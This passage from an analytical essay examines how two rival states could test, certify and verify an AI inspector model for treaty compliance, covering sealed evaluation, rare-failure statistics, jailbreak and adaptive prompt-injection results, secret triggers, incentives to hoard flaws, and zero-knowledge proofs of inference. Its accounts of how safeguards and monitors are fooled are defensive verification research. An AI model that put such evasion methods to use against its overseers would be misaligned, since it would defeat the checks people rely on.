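Tests are easier to protect than training examples, because the inspector does not have to learn from them. B can also test its own copy of the weights in private. This is harder when B wants A to believe the result, for example because B is rejecting a candidate that A prefers. A will suspect B of inventing the score, but B does not want to show A the test cases.

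Commitments and a sealed computer can help the two states test the inspector without revealing secret examples. B publishes a commitment to its test cases and their correct answers before the states finish training the inspector, so B cannot choose cases to suit the finished model. Both states then record the hash of the final weights. The sealed computer checks the tests against the commitment and the weights against the hash, runs the tests, releases only the score and erases everything else.

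*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which a trusted execution environment receives an encrypted model and an encrypted test set and outputs one combined result. Google has since tried the idea on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran private safety tests on it inside a protected Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, using reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. They put the extra computing needed for such protection at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The trial was a large advance on the 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, which used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

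Rivals could not accept the trial's arrangements unchanged. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. The testers could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source and confirm that the copy was identical. Staff at AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the test, decrypted and graded the model's answers, so more than a combined score seems to have left the chip. A and B would have to write an automatic grader and agree on it in advance.

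Even a single score out of 500 reveals up to log₂ 501, or about nine, bits of information. Separate scores for each type of violation would reveal more. From a low one, A would learn both that B knows about a method of cheating and that the inspector often misses it. Repeated scoring is worse still, because A could find out whether B tests for one kind of evidence by submitting a version of the inspector that ignores it and seeing whether the score falls. The sealed computer should therefore score only weights that both states have submitted, and release only "pass" or "fail" if that is enough.

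A also has to know that B's labels are correct. B could label lawful logs as violations to make a good inspector fail, and the commitment would only lock in the wrong labels. The states could agree to open a random sample of the cases after scoring. If B has mislabelled 50 out of 500, opening 30 gives A about a 96% chance of finding at least one. B can then no longer use those 30 as secret tests, and A learns what they were designed to detect.

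## What can each side's own tests prove?

If B finds a flaw in the inspector, it can easily prove it to A. Suppose the inspector answers "no violation found" about a file that plainly describes a forbidden run. B can give A the file, and A can run its own copy of the inspector on it and see the same verdict. B has no comparable way to show that an inspector has no flaws. Like examining the weights, the acceptance testing that each state does before it agrees to be bound by the verdicts can therefore justify refusing a model more easily than accepting one.

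### An acceptance procedure

A workable procedure might look like this:

1. Both states record the hash of the candidate's weights and of every setting that affects its answers, including the wording of the question.
2. Each tests its own copy in private for an agreed period, perhaps six months, with whatever files and methods it likes.
3. Each publishes a commitment to its list of findings. A finding consists of an input file, the verdict the inspector gave and the verdict the state considers correct.
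4. Once both commitments are public, the states open their lists and rerun each other's findings.
5. They assign each confirmed finding to a severity class, then accept, repair or reject the model.

Without the commitments, A could wait for B's list and then report only the flaws B had already found, which would make A look cooperative without revealing anything new.

| Severity | Example | What follows |
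|---|---|---|
| Critical | A host can get "no violation found" whenever it wants, or an outsider can trigger a false "violation" | Reject the model, or rebuild it |
| Serious | The inspector misses a common kind of violation, or catches far fewer of one state's violations | Repair it and test again |
| Minor | The inspector answers "cannot tell" about a rare file format | Accept it, and agree on a fallback for that format |

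The states should define these classes before either has findings to defend, and should use numbers where they can. They might call a flaw critical if the same trick works on more than 10% of new files. Without definitions agreed in advance, A could label every flaw in a model it dislikes as critical. The states may still disagree about whether an ambiguous file describes a violation.

A repair usually means further training, which changes weights throughout the network. The repaired model has a new hash, and the old results describe a model that neither state will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. By that standard, A and B must return to the first step after every repair. They can reuse their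 old test files, but a model that has just been trained on those files will pass them even if the underlying weakness remains.

### What a clean set of tests rules out

If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests find it at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 1% of cases, the chance that 300 tests reveal it at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out a fault that appears in more than one in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

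Repeated repairs weaken this assurance. A model with a fault that shows up in 1% of tests still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If A and B tested 14 versions with faults of that size, using 300 new tests for each, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one version passed by luck. They should increase the number of tests with every round.

Checking for partiality takes more tests than checking for gross errors. If the inspector catches 90% of B's violations and 87% of A's, the states would need about 1,800 test violations from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes they accept the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists.

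Random tests will almost never find a secret trigger, such as the 20-letter string considered earlier. If the trigger is a string of 128 random bits, each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The formula applies only to cases drawn at random, not to files a host chooses in order to cheat.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Rare random errors matter more for false alarms than for missed violations. If the inspector clears a damning log once in 10,000 readings, A is unlikely to risk a violation on those odds. But if an inspection covers 100,000 innocent files and one flagged file is enough for a "violation" verdict, an inspector that wrongly flags one file in 10,000 would accuse almost every honest host. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 5% per inspection, it could wrongly flag only about one file in two million. Confirming that rate directly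 would take a test on about 6 million innocent files with no false alarms.

Researchers have found ways to estimate such rates from fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, even if it had not produced one. They extended the trend among the ten riskiest questions to predict the worst risk in much larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst risk among 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time.

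An inspector that answers immediately suits this method, because a tester can read the probability of each verdict from a single run. If the inspector writes working notes first, the notes will vary between runs, so the tester must repeat the run many times. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, which is reasonable for an honest host's files but not for files designed to deceive.

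Repeated runs can reveal failures that a single run misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Harmless rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so A and B should test each case in more than one wording.

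To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They built an altered copy of the model that fails more often, sampled from that copy, and corrected for the alteration:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ*ᵢ* [*P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th of *k* answers from the altered copy, *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and the copy give that answer, and *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inspector clears a certain damning log once in 10,000 runs, and the altered copy clears it once in ten. Each of the copy's failures therefore counts as about 0.001 of a failure. The copy fails about 50 times in 500 runs, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

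*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) went further by training the altered copy to fail. For certain events rarer than one in 10 million, this method needed over 800 times less computing on average than direct sampling, even counting the computing used for training. The estimates were rough, with 95% of them within a factor of about 16 of the true value when each used 128 samples. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion weights.

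Another method needs no altered copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause them at intervals to duplicate the ones that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. They weight each answer so that the estimate is correct on average however they choose which to duplicate or drop, but poor choices make it noisy. In one test, good guidance for these choices made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while random guidance made it more than five times less efficient.

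An estimate can also be falsely reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied failures that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Methods that searched for failing inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero, even though such inputs existed. Another method tended to overestimate the risk, which may be the better error for a state deciding whether to trust an inspector.

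None of this would expose a secret trigger. Angell, Yang and Liu all hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model fails on it, so the tester must already have the trigger. Even if an 800-fold gain applied to guessing triggers, it would shorten the 128-bit search by less than ten bits.

### What attackers found in 2025 and 2026

A cheating host chooses its files, so A and B also need testers who try to make the inspector fail. The closest evidence comes from attacks on AI safeguards, such as filters that read text and decide whether to allow it.

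Anthropic has run some of the largest such tests. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it offered rewards to anyone who could get detailed information about dangerous weapons past its filters. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a flaw as serious if one method of attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

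| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers attacked the final version for about 1,700 hours and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. But these numbers are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If attempts were independent, testers would have found at most one flaw about 12% of the time even if the final version were no better than the earliest, and about half the time if it were only as good as the two-stage filter.

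The two-stage filter also shows how much test results depend on who does the testing. No participant in the reward programme found a single method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools. If A and B had relied on the programme alone, they would have missed these methods.

Fixed tests can be even more misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of them reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers used attackers that revised each attempt based on the defence's response to the last. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all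 of them.

In one of these results, the developers of a defence called MetaSecAlign had trained a model to resist examples of known attacks, much as A and B might repair their inspector by training it on the flaws they had found. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the model, but an adaptive attacker had a 96% success rate. After a repair, the states would therefore need to let their attackers start again instead of just rerunning old files.

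The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of several defences on a small Chinese model. The most successful attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Because the size of the gap depends on the attacker, A cannot apply a standard correction to B's score on fixed tests. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a related case study showing that the choice of attack strategy can make tests of a monitoring system misleading.

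*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before releasing it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This supports using a simple filter to limit the inspector to three verdicts, though such a filter cannot tell whether a verdict is correct.

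Safeguards have improved, at least on some models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute's team of attackers, which Davies leads, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

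Models also differ greatly in how well they resist attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models and broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Davies found that a model's general capability is a poor guide to its resistance to attack, so A and B cannot assume that the most capable candidate is also the most robust.

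Their inspector would face harder conditions than most of these systems. Both states hold its weights, and Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A state can also spend far more than seven hours or $300. Even a long and skilful campaign that finds nothing would leave doubt, because such tests can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

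### Should a state report a flaw or keep it?

The procedure relies on each state to report what it finds, but a state that finds a critical flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it when it is inspected itself. Suppose A has found a way to make the inspector clear any file. An undetected forbidden run by A is worth 10 to A, as in the earlier example, and an undetected run by B is worth −15 to A. If either state reports the flaw, they repair it before anyone can use it. A's results are as follows.

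| | B has not found the flaw | B has found it and reports it | B has found it and keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A keeps it | 10 | 0 | −5 |

A does not know whether B has found the flaw. Let *q* be the probability that it has. If B reports what it finds, A expects 10 × (1 − *q*) from keeping the flaw. If B keeps what it finds, A expects

10 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q* = 10 − 15*q*.

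With *q* = 0.3, these come to 7 and 5.5. Reporting brings A nothing, so A does better by keeping the flaw whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if each state has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw and both keep what they find, each can expect 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = −1.5 per flaw, compared with 0 if both always reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes once *q* exceeds two thirds. At *q* = 0.8, keeping the flaw is worth 2 to A if B is a reporter and −2 if B is a hoarder, so neither policy is best against both kinds of rival. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state keeps such a flaw half the time. More testing by both sides therefore helps by finding more flaws and making each one riskier to keep.

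A and B can roughly estimate *q* when they open their lists. If six of the ten flaws B reported are also on A's list, A finds about 60% of what B finds. But this estimate covers only the flaws they were willing to report. Some flaws also work for only one side, such as a misleading phrase in the language of A's engineers. B couldn't use that flaw to cheat even if B found it, so A would have nothing to fear from keeping it secret.

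### Payments and neutral testers

A payment for each reported flaw could persuade A to report the flaws it finds. In the example with *q* = 0.3, the payment would have to exceed 7. B might agree to pay 8, because it could lose 15 from an undetected run by A. However, A could then plant flaws in the model and collect payments for reporting them. It could also sell B its less useful flaws and keep the best one.

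Paying outsiders avoids some of this and has a better record. Participants in Anthropic's tests found 21 serious flaws across the four designs. If outsiders had an even chance of finding and reporting A's flaw, the value of keeping it would fall from 7 to 3.5 when B is a reporter. But A could secretly offer an outsider more than the official reward, and a state that expected to hide forbidden runs for years could offer a great deal. Cankaya also relies on open testing, arguing that an attacker would have to find a flaw that all the public testers had missed. That is an obstacle for A, but Anthropic's experience with outside experts suggests that a well-equipped team can overcome it.

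Neutral testers have also found vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of them. It shares its findings with the developers, and in 2025 it worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting computer security's disclosure practices to AI safeguards. But these companies wanted to fix their products, while A and B may each want the other to remain ignorant of any vulnerabilities.

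The testers would also have to be neutral between the two states. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and the industry, and that a separate body audit the auditors. They also want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. A and B could adapt most of this by paying equal shares into a common fund. But an institute in a country allied with A might tell A about a flaw first, and either state might infiltrate the institute. The testers should therefore send every finding to both states at the same time, and the states should hire teams from several countries. Brundage and colleagues concede that the levels of auditing meant to rule out serious deception are not yet feasible, even for a single company.

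### Planted flaws and last-minute changes

A neutral party could also plant flaws to see whether the states report them. Suppose it plants 20, and B reports 16 of them along with 8 that nobody planted. If the unplanted flaws were as hard to find as the planted ones, B found about 80% of them too, so there were about ten and B missed about two. If A reports only 6 of the 20, A is either careless or withholding what it found, and either way its clean report deserves little weight.

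Planting flaws to test the states' honesty works only if they cannot tell planted flaws from natural ones. Otherwise, state A could report all the planted flaws and conceal the natural ones. If the states have repeated the training, they know the true weights and would notice any alteration. The neutral party would therefore have to hide its flaws in the training data of a rehearsal model, let both states test that model, and then disclose what it had planted. The states would then retrain without the planted data and test the new weights. In one auditing game, three of four teams found a planted objective. Such games suggest that planted behaviour can measure a tester's skill, but using it to measure the honesty of rival states is still only a proposal.

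Another idea, so far only a proposal, is to change the model's weights slightly at random after the testing period. A and B would draw a joint random seed and use it to make the change, perhaps through a short round of extra training on agreed examples in random order. A flaw that depends on the exact weights might then stop working. If A's flaw had only a 20% chance of surviving, the value to A of keeping it secret would fall from 7 to 1.4, and a payment of 1.5 would be enough to make A report it.

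Many flaws, however, do not depend on the exact weights. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a researcher says that attacks his team found on small open-weight models worked directly on leading ones. A weakness shared by such different models would probably survive a slight change to one of them. A can also make a thousand random variants of its own and keep only the flaws that work on nearly all of them. A larger change would remove more flaws but make the earlier tests less informative about the final model. As with the joint seed, the states would have to prevent repeated redraws, for instance with a fixed pass mark and a limit on the number of draws.

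A single change after testing would also help only briefly, because A could start searching the final weights the next day. The states could instead make a new change for each inspection after the host has frozen its records, as with the random draw between models. A's file would then have to fool a model A had never seen. If the file fooled 60% of variants, A would face a 40% chance of being caught, twice what was needed to deter it in the earlier example. If it fooled 95%, the chance would be only 5%. A and B would also have to certify the method for making variants, as well as the original weights, and test a sample of the variants. If 300 random variants all passed, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of variants would fail the same tests.

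## How can both sides know that the certified model gave the verdict?

Suppose A and B have certified an inspector, and B receives the message "no violation found" from a computer on A's territory. Anyone could have typed that message, so B needs evidence that the certified weights produced it, using the agreed question and settings and A's genuine records.

### One hash for the model and its settings

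The two states must first fix exactly what they certified. They could hash the whole weights file at once, but it is more useful to hash it in pieces and join the results in a Merkle tree, which hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four pieces with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ).

Changing any weight changes the root. Someone who has the root can check the third piece without seeing the others, using only *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, or 140,000 pieces of one megabyte, and checking one piece requires 18 hashes, which total 576 bytes. If the copy on the inspection computer doesn't match, the two states can find the damaged piece instead of arguing about the whole file.

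The same weights can behave differently under different software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that offered the model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the most likely words from being chosen, so the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters.

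A and B therefore have to fix the settings too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator must record to repeat a run exactly. For an inspector, the main items are:

- the exact bytes of the question and of the template around it, and the code that divides text into tokens
- the number format, since rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits produces a different model
- the software versions, the type and number of chips, and how the chips share the work
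- how many texts the computer processes together
- the sampling settings, the stopping rule and the random seed.

A and B would add to the list the rule for cutting long files into sections and the filter that turns the model's output into a verdict. They would then hash the list together with the root of the weights, and both would sign the hash.

If the model chooses its words partly at random, neither state should pick the seed alone. Suppose the inspector catches a certain violation 80% of the time and its misses are random. If A picks the seed, it can try five in private and has a 67% chance of finding at least one that gives "no violation found". The two states should agree in advance only on how to draw the seed, then draw it jointly after A has frozen its records. Alternatively, they can make the model always choose its most likely next token, which needs no seed.

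### Binding and hiding

A commitment is binding if the party that made it cannot later open it to a different file, and hiding if nobody else can work out the contents. If both states hold the inspector's weights, the commitment only needs to be binding, so a plain Merkle root is enough.

A's records need both properties. If A hashes them in pieces, it must add a fresh random number to every piece. Otherwise, B could guess the short entries one at a time, even if the archive as a whole is impossible to guess.

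Neither property is evidence of which file the computer used. A could keep the certified weights on a disk for B to check, but get its verdict from another program. B must therefore have a proof of the computation, repeat the computation, or trust the chip that ran it.

### How a proof of inference works

Running a finished model is called inference. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, A would convince B of the following statement: "I know records *x* and a random number *r* such that

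H(*r* ‖ *x*) = *c* and F(*W*, *q*, *x*, *s*) = *v*."

Here *c* is A's commitment to its records, F is the agreed program, *W* the certified weights, *q* the question, *s* the seed and *v* the verdict. B knows everything except *x* and *r*. The proof has five steps.

1. A runs the model on its records and saves every intermediate value.
2. Software expresses the run as a long list of equations.
3. A commits to the intermediate values.
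4. A hash of everything committed so far supplies random multipliers. A uses them to combine the equations into a few, and proves that those hold.
5. B checks the proof against the root of the weights, the commitment to the records and the verdict.

Most of the equations are simple. If two weights are 3 and −2 and the inputs are 5 and 4, one equation requires the result to be 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. Rounding takes a little more work. To divide 7 by 4 and round down, A supplies two whole numbers *a* and *b* with

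7 = 4*a* + *b* and 0 ≤ *b* < 4,

which only *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 satisfy. For more complicated functions, the software requires each input and output to appear together in an agreed table.

B doesn't have to check billions of equations one by one. Let *eᵢ* be the difference between the two sides of equation *i*, which is zero if the equation holds. With random multipliers *ρᵢ*, the proof establishes that

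*ρ*₁*e*₁ + *ρ*₂*e*₂ + … + *ρₙeₙ* = 0.

If even one equation is false, the sum will almost certainly not be zero. The system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its multipliers from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. Allowing for every step of the proof, the chance that a false statement passes is about 1 in 10³¹.

This arithmetic wraps round at a fixed prime number. In Solberg's system the prime is 2,130,706,433, so totals of 5 and 2,130,706,438 satisfy the same equations. A dishonest prover could use this to change the computation and still satisfy the equations. Solberg therefore adds limits that keep every total below the prime.

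B needs to trust only its own checking program, because a correct checker will reject a false statement whatever faults A's software has. A has to trust the software that writes the proof, because someone who had rigged that software could hide A's secrets in the proof, which can be many megabytes long. A should therefore write the software itself or inspect it closely.

### What proofs cost from 2024 to 2026

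zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, was the first system to make such proofs practical for models with more than ten billion weights. Progress since then has been fast.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million weights | About an hour | 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One Nvidia A100 |
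| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Under 25 seconds | Ordinary processor |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 16 billion of them used per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | One Nvidia H100 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |

Qu, Sun and colleagues report in *zkGPT* that their system is about 185 times as fast as ZKML. Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, though it runs on a much newer chip. Published times don't always hold on other machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a rerun of zkLLM's public code, on a different version of the chip and with made-up weights, took about 25 minutes, nearly twice the original time.

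Some estimates greatly overstate how long proofs take. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation in which zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, at 803 seconds per token. A model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. But once the text exists, the model can process every position in a single pass, and one 803-second proof can cover them all. Cankaya's estimate uses this single-pass method.

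On that basis, proving 300 verdicts on files of up to 2,048 tokens would take

300 × 803 seconds = 240,900 seconds,

or about 67 GPU-hours, which costs around $134 at $2 an hour. zkLLM also needs 986 seconds to commit to the weights, but A would have to do that only once.

Neither of the two leading systems of 2026 fits an inspection as it stands. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November as a way for a company to prove which model answered a customer, and suggested that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve hides the weights from a customer who already knows the prompt. A and B both know the weights, but only A may see the records, so their proof must hide the records instead. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that can hide the input as well as the weights.

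According to Solberg, FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a one-word verdict, but not for an inspector that writes long notes first. Sable covers whole answers, random sampling and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They reveal some information about the values inside the computation, which in an inspection would come from A's secret records.

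### Should A prove every verdict or only a sample?

Cankaya suggests proving a random sample of requests to reduce the computation needed. He imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, and calculates that 100 more chips running zkLLM could prove about 11,000 of those requests. If no proof failed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. The check could still miss nearly five million forbidden requests a day, but it would expose a state cheating on a large scale.

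But sampling is as weak here as in checks of training, because a host may need to change the verdict on only one file to hide a forbidden run. If A's archive contains 100,000 files and B asks for proofs on 300, the chance that B picks the altered one is 0.3%.

Several faster methods have the same weakness because they check only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests proofs of sampled layers on models up to Llama-2-70B, though with only one run at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens commitments at chosen points. It produces its evidence in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights, but gives up the full cryptographic guarantee. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third system whose default settings let a company replace just under half of the tokens in any answer.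 That may be acceptable to a customer who fears getting a cheaper model, but B would be relying on an answer in which one wrong token is enough to clear a violation.

A should ideally prove every verdict. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 100,000 files of that length would cost $6,400, or somewhat more with zero knowledge. B would need about 530 hours to check them on one processor core, but it could divide the work among many cores. Two years earlier, at zkLLM's speed, proofs for the same number of files at half the length would have taken more than 22,000 GPU-hours.

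B should learn only the final verdict, because 100,000 separate ones would reveal far more about A's archive. A would therefore need one more proof showing that it holds a valid proof for every file and that none of the hidden verdicts was "violation". Cryptographers call a proof about other proofs recursive. Solberg has built only the first component of a recursive layer for Sable. The unfinished layer and the missing zero knowledge together are now a bigger obstacle for A and B than the price of computing.

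### The model that runs and the model in the proof

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while most language models use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step. A prover therefore usually converts the model into a whole-number version, which does not always give the same answer as the original. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the two differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

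Most of these differences probably have little effect on the quality of the answers. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after Solberg converted them. But if A and B certified the floating-point model and A proved a verdict from the whole-number version, the proof would be about a model that neither state had tested.

Song considers this mismatch a fundamental flaw. A company has to use floating-point software to serve customers at full speed, but the converted model would sometimes give a different answer, and then even an honest company could not prove the answer it gave. Song proposes checking samples of the floating-point computation and tolerating small rounding errors.

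A and B have an easier solution because they have no existing customers. They can convert the model to whole-number arithmetic before acceptance testing, certify that version and use no other. The conversion must come before the tests because A might be able to train a model that behaves well in floating point but misbehaves once converted. The converted model loses some accuracy and speed.

Using whole numbers would also make the inspector easier to run on different machines. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, presents software from the company Pelloran that gave identical results on two unrelated families of processor. It also ran a model with 106 billion weights across three machines and got exactly the same output as on one. The software offers no privacy by itself, because whoever runs the model sees the input.

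### Are these the real records?

Even a perfect proof shows only that the certified model reached this verdict on the files A committed to. A could fabricate 100,000 innocent files, commit to them and truthfully prove that the inspector found no violation.

The best protection is to make A commit to its records as it creates them, before it knows what B will ask. For data-centre traffic, Cankaya proposes small devices called network taps. A glass splitter copies the light in a cable, and the tap hashes the copied data in groups without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the building. A keeps the data and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else. Months later, B can name some of the hashes and require A to feed the matching data into the inspection, and A fails if it can't produce that data.

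Taps would capture the data that A's chips sent and received, but not the meetings and messages in which engineers discussed what the work was for. A could send B a hash of its mail archive every night, so that later changes to the archive could be detected. To deceive the inspector, A would then have to write misleading messages at the time, keep them consistent with the chip traffic and hold its real discussions elsewhere. This would be harder than editing the archive after an inspection begins, but a state that planned its violation in advance could do it.

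Checking the records against their hashes adds almost no time to a proof. By Solberg's figures for the hash function BLAKE3, the main part of the proof takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. A file of 4,096 tokens contains about 16 kilobytes of text, so that part takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 92.5 seconds for the model.

### Running the model on three computers

B can repeat the computation instead of asking for a proof, but B's computer would then have to read A's records. Cankaya's main design, which keeps proofs as a backup, allows this and controls everything that leaves the room.

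The room is in A's data centre and holds at least three small computer clusters. A, B and a third party each trust a different cluster, and the clusters use different hardware and software. Passive glass splitters send the same records and instructions to every cluster. Each cluster checks the records against their hashes, runs the model and reports a verdict. If the verdicts match, the result leaves the room and both A and B see it. If they don't, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

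B can rely on the verdict because its own cluster reached it. A can check that the answer B's cluster sent out exactly matches A's own answer. A's equipment converts the light signal to electricity and back, then sends it on at a fixed or random time, to stop B's hardware from hiding a message in the timing or colour of the light. B gets a copy of the outgoing signal, so it can check that A hasn't altered the answer.

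A fast AI chip is too complicated for even its owner to trust completely. Cankaya would put a very simple trusted computer in charge of each chip. When the task is to check an earlier claim, this computer gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed result, then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A rigged chip can't repeat the expected answer because it was never given it. In a new inspection there is no earlier claim, so B would have to compare the results of several chips from different makers, or check some of the work on ordinary processors.

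The matching rule also gives each state a veto. A can set up its cluster to report something else when it detects a violation, which stops the verdict from being released. B can misuse the rule too, by having its cluster disagree deliberately to send B one bit about A's records. Cankaya wants to limit the number of such disagreements. A and B should also agree that a second disagreement on the same records counts as "cannot tell", with whatever consequences they have set for that verdict, so that A can't suppress an accusation by blocking it. Comparing outputs with the third cluster usually shows which of the other two differs.

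### Getting exactly the same answer

If honest computers running the same model sometimes gave different outputs, a cheater could blame a mismatch on rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because a busy service groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them.

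One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test of such software from Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs were identical. It reports a performance penalty of about 61.5%, while *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, reports a throughput loss of about 20%. Either would be acceptable for an inspection.

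Ordinary software can also give repeatable results if the operator records the settings listed above, including the batch size at each step. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other texts in a batch affected the result, but their content never did. An inspection computer serves no other customers, so A and B could process one file at a time.

The chips don't have to be identical. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test of the most complicated part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover other makers' chips or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do.

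Such imitation is slow but manageable. Cankaya says it is at least ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic. At ten times slower, checking 100,000 files of 4,096 tokens with a 70-billion-weight model would take roughly 410 days on one large server processor, or four days on a hundred. A model that uses only whole numbers would not need imitation, so B could run it on any chips it trusted.

### Why a close match is not enough

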